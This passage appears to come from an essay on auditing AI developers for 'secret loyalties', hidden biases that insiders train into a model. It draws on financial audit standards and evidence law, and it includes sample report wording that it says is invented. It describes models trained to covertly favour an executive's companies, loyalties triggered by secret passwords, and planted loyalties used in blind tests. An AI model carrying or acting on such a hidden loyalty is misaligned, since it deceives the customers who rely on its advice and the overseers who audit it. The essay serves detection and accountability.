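| | Important but confined | Important and widespread |
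|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor cannot get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An auditor issues an adverse opinion when there is enough evidence to conclude that the accounts as a whole are misleading. If the evidence is insufficient, the auditor issues a disclaimer, which gives no opinion. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, the American standard on these opinions, an auditor who believes the accounts contain important errors cannot issue a disclaimer to avoid saying so.

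If managers restrict the audit, the Irish standard requires the auditor to ask them to remove the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor tells the board, unless all its members are managers, and looks for other ways to get the evidence. If that fails and a widespread problem could go undetected as a result, the auditor must withdraw where possible and otherwise disclaim an opinion. Under PCAOB standards, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when a client significantly limits the audit.

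When an AI developer's executives are the suspects, the auditor should normally stay, complete the work that is still possible and publish a disclaimer of opinion with the reasons. Withdrawing is a poor response because it may be what the executives want.

A qualified opinion is also less suitable for this kind of audit than for a financial one. If a financial auditor cannot count the stock in one small warehouse, the error can be no larger than the value of what the warehouse could hold. But a small dataset that an AI developer withholds may contain all the evidence that matters. When the suspects choose what to withhold, the auditor should usually give no conclusion about any model for which the missing evidence could change the finding.

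The PCAOB bars auditors who disclaim an opinion from listing the procedures they performed or approving individual items in the accounts, since either could overshadow the disclaimer. An AI company could similarly advertise that its public chatbot had passed 10,000 tests and omit that the auditor never saw the training data. Other researchers need to know what the auditor tried, so a reasonable compromise is to list the tests in a technical annex and state in the opening paragraph what the auditor could not access.

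### Should a refusal count against the company?

An adverse inference is a conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the party that withheld or destroyed it. Brundage and colleagues cite ISA 705 and AS 3105 as precedents for drawing one, but neither instructs auditors to presume guilt. The nearest support in ISA 705 is a remark that restrictions by management may affect the auditor's assessment of fraud risk.

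Courts provide a better precedent. Dropkin (2002) explains in *Spoliation Inference* that American judges often tell jurors they may infer that a party destroyed evidence because it was unfavourable. In a 2021 case brought by the Federal Trade Commission, the defendant, Noland, learned of the agency's investigation and the next day told his team to use encrypted messaging with automatic deletion. They later deleted the apps from their phones. The court allowed an adverse inference, and the timing was the most decisive factor, according to the legal site eDiscoveryLaw.

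An inference may also follow when a company breaks a duty to keep records. The National Law Review describes a case against Capitol, a government contractor whose contract required it to keep information about where its products came from. Capitol had not done so, and the court held that the other side was entitled to an inference that the products came from countries the contract did not allow. A clause requiring an AI company to preserve its training records could therefore be valuable even if someone destroys the records.

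The main argument for adverse inference is that, without it, guilty executives do better by refusing access than by cooperating. They also control most of the evidence, so it seems unfair for its absence to disadvantage the auditor. But innocent companies may have reasons to refuse, and governments misread Iraq's obstruction as a sign of weapons it no longer had. An inference against a company also doesn't identify the guilty person. A general counsel might have refused access without knowing that the chief technology officer had anything to hide.

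Judges can weigh these considerations after hearing both sides. The court in *Confidential Informant 59-05071 v. USA* quoted earlier decisions holding that the response to lost evidence should depend on the degree of fault and the harm to the case, rather than on fixed rules. A private auditor cannot compel testimony or hold a trial, so it should report the refusal, the reasons for it and any alternatives the company rejected, and leave a formal inference of guilt to a court or regulator. Such an inference is most defensible when the company had a clear duty to provide or preserve specific evidence, knew that the auditor wanted it and had no remaining legitimate objection.

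A regulator or customer may still act without inferring guilt. A hospital can decline to use a model because its developer won't provide enough evidence about it, just as it would decline an untested drug without suspecting the manufacturer of hiding a danger.

### Wording for four outcomes

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state their scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. The samples below show how the opening conclusion might read for four different outcomes. Their names, dates and numbers are invented.

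**A loyalty found and attributed**

> Between 4 March and 20 June, Model A secretly favoured companies owned by the chief executive, Jane Doe. Training on 12,000 answers about accounting software caused this bias. Ms Doe ordered those answers, knew their purpose and told staff to conceal it. We rely on messages from an outside supplier, logs from the cloud provider and two witnesses who worked separately. Ms Doe denies the allegation, and her reply follows our findings. We have not decided whether anyone broke the law.

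**A loyalty found but not attributed**

> Between 4 March and 20 June, Model A secretly favoured companies owned by the chief executive. Somebody wrote training instructions to produce this result and hid their purpose from reviewers. We could not establish who did this or who, if anyone, ordered it. The login records for the relevant week are missing. We neither accuse nor clear any individual.

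If intent is also unproved, the auditor should write "favouritism" instead of "loyalty" and list accidental training among the possible causes.

**No loyalty found, with full access**

> We received all the access we requested and found no secret loyalty in Model A, as customers used it between 1 and 30 June. In blind trials, our tests found seven of ten loyalties we had planted in copies of the model. The tests could miss a loyalty that is better hidden or needs a secret password. This conclusion applies only to the weights, prompts and routing rules listed in the annex.

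**No conclusion, because the company refused access**

> We express no conclusion on whether Model A has a secret loyalty. Citing trade secrets, the company refused to show us its training data for March or to let us interview four engineers in private. On 9 June it rejected our offer to examine the data in a secure facility. We could not get equivalent evidence elsewhere. The refusal does not prove that a loyalty exists, and this statement is not a clean result.

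A clean result needs an expiry condition because companies change their products often. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit conclusion remain valid only while its assumptions hold. A company that replaces a model's weights a week after publication should not be able to keep advertising the old result.

### Who receives the report

The right recipient depends on whom the evidence implicates.

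| Who the evidence implicates | Who receives the full report first |
|---|---|
| The chief executive | The body that ordered the audit, and independent directors |
| The chief executive and some directors | The body that ordered the audit, and a committee of other directors if it can act without the suspects |
| Most of the board, or a shareholder who controls it | A regulator or court with authority over the company |
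| A senior government official | A court or legislative committee outside that official's control |
| Nobody | The whole board, after the auditor removes details that could identify witnesses |

Under IAASB's fraud standard, financial auditors likewise report suspected management fraud to the board, unless all its members are managers, and consider whether law or professional ethics requires or permits a report to an outside authority. IAASA notes that Irish auditors of companies of particular public interest must also tell the relevant authority about anything that might lead them to qualify their opinion, give an adverse one, or refuse to give one. An auditor whom an AI developer's directors hire privately may have no such legal route, so the second recipient named in the mandate should be outside the company.

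The public report should state the conclusion, list the affected model versions and dates, and say what evidence the company withheld. Customers need enough detail to review past decisions. For example, a hospital that chose its accounting supplier on the model's advice may want to run the selection again. The auditor should not publish a password that activates a secret loyalty in the model while anyone can still use that model.

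### What the accused may see and answer

An executive facing a public accusation should see the draft passages about them, the documents and logs behind those passages, and any evidence in their favour. If someone else used the executive's account on the night of the upload, the auditor must disclose that even if it weakens the case. The executive's own expert should be able to repeat the important tests in a secure facility, with the same prompts, checkpoints and reference models.

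The executive should not receive witnesses' names, full interview notes or leads about other suspects. A court may later order more disclosure, and it can protect witnesses in ways an auditor cannot.

Fifteen working days would be a reasonable starting point for the executive's reply, with more time if the technical evidence is extensive. Without a deadline, this step can delay a report for years. British public inquiries usually let people respond to criticism before publication, and critics blamed this practice for some of the delay to the Iraq Inquiry, which took seven years. The auditor should test any new evidence in the reply before finishing the report. The auditor should also publish the reply, or a summary the executive accepts, and explain any changes it led to.

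The executive should have a lawyer who does not also represent the company. The executive should not use subordinates to question witnesses or search company systems for a defence. Independent directors may need to suspend the executive's authority over staff and records during the investigation. They should announce any suspension as a precautionary measure, because the investigation has not yet reached a finding.

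AI auditing has no settled standard of proof for naming somebody. A sensible rule would require the auditor to consider the allegation highly probable, to have supporting evidence from at least two sources that the accused could not control, and to have investigated the other explanations in the table. Junior engineers who followed instructions without understanding them should be identified by role, not name. The auditor should leave criminal guilt to the courts, as the IAASB expects of financial auditors. If later evidence clears an accused executive, the correction should be as prominent as the accusation.

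### What happens to the deployed model

A biased recommendation does customers the same harm whether an executive, an intruder or an accident caused it. The company should therefore act on evidence of favouritism without waiting for the auditor to establish who was responsible.

The right response depends on what the model can do and how likely it is to have a secret loyalty. With the illustrative figures above, that chance is 5 per cent if the only evidence is the company's refusal to hand over data. This rarely justifies withdrawing a model that millions of people use, but it may justify keeping the model out of the training of its successors until the auditor has seen the missing data. A positive test that raises the chance to about half calls for stronger measures, such as stopping the model from choosing suppliers, screening job applicants or approving code on its own.

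If the auditor confirms favouritism, the company should usually return to a checkpoint from before the suspected change, once the auditor has saved the current model and tested the older one. The older model may lack recent security fixes, so the company might have to restrict some features or use another developer's model for sensitive work. If the current model controls important systems and no safe substitute exists, people may have to take over those tasks temporarily, even at considerable cost.

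The suspects should not make these decisions. A regulator or court can order a restriction if it has the legal power, and independent directors can act sooner if they control the company. A private auditor can only recommend one, but should do so immediately if waiting for the final report would put customers at risk. Before the company deploys a retrained version, the auditor should examine the new training data and repeat the tests, including those that found the original favouritism.
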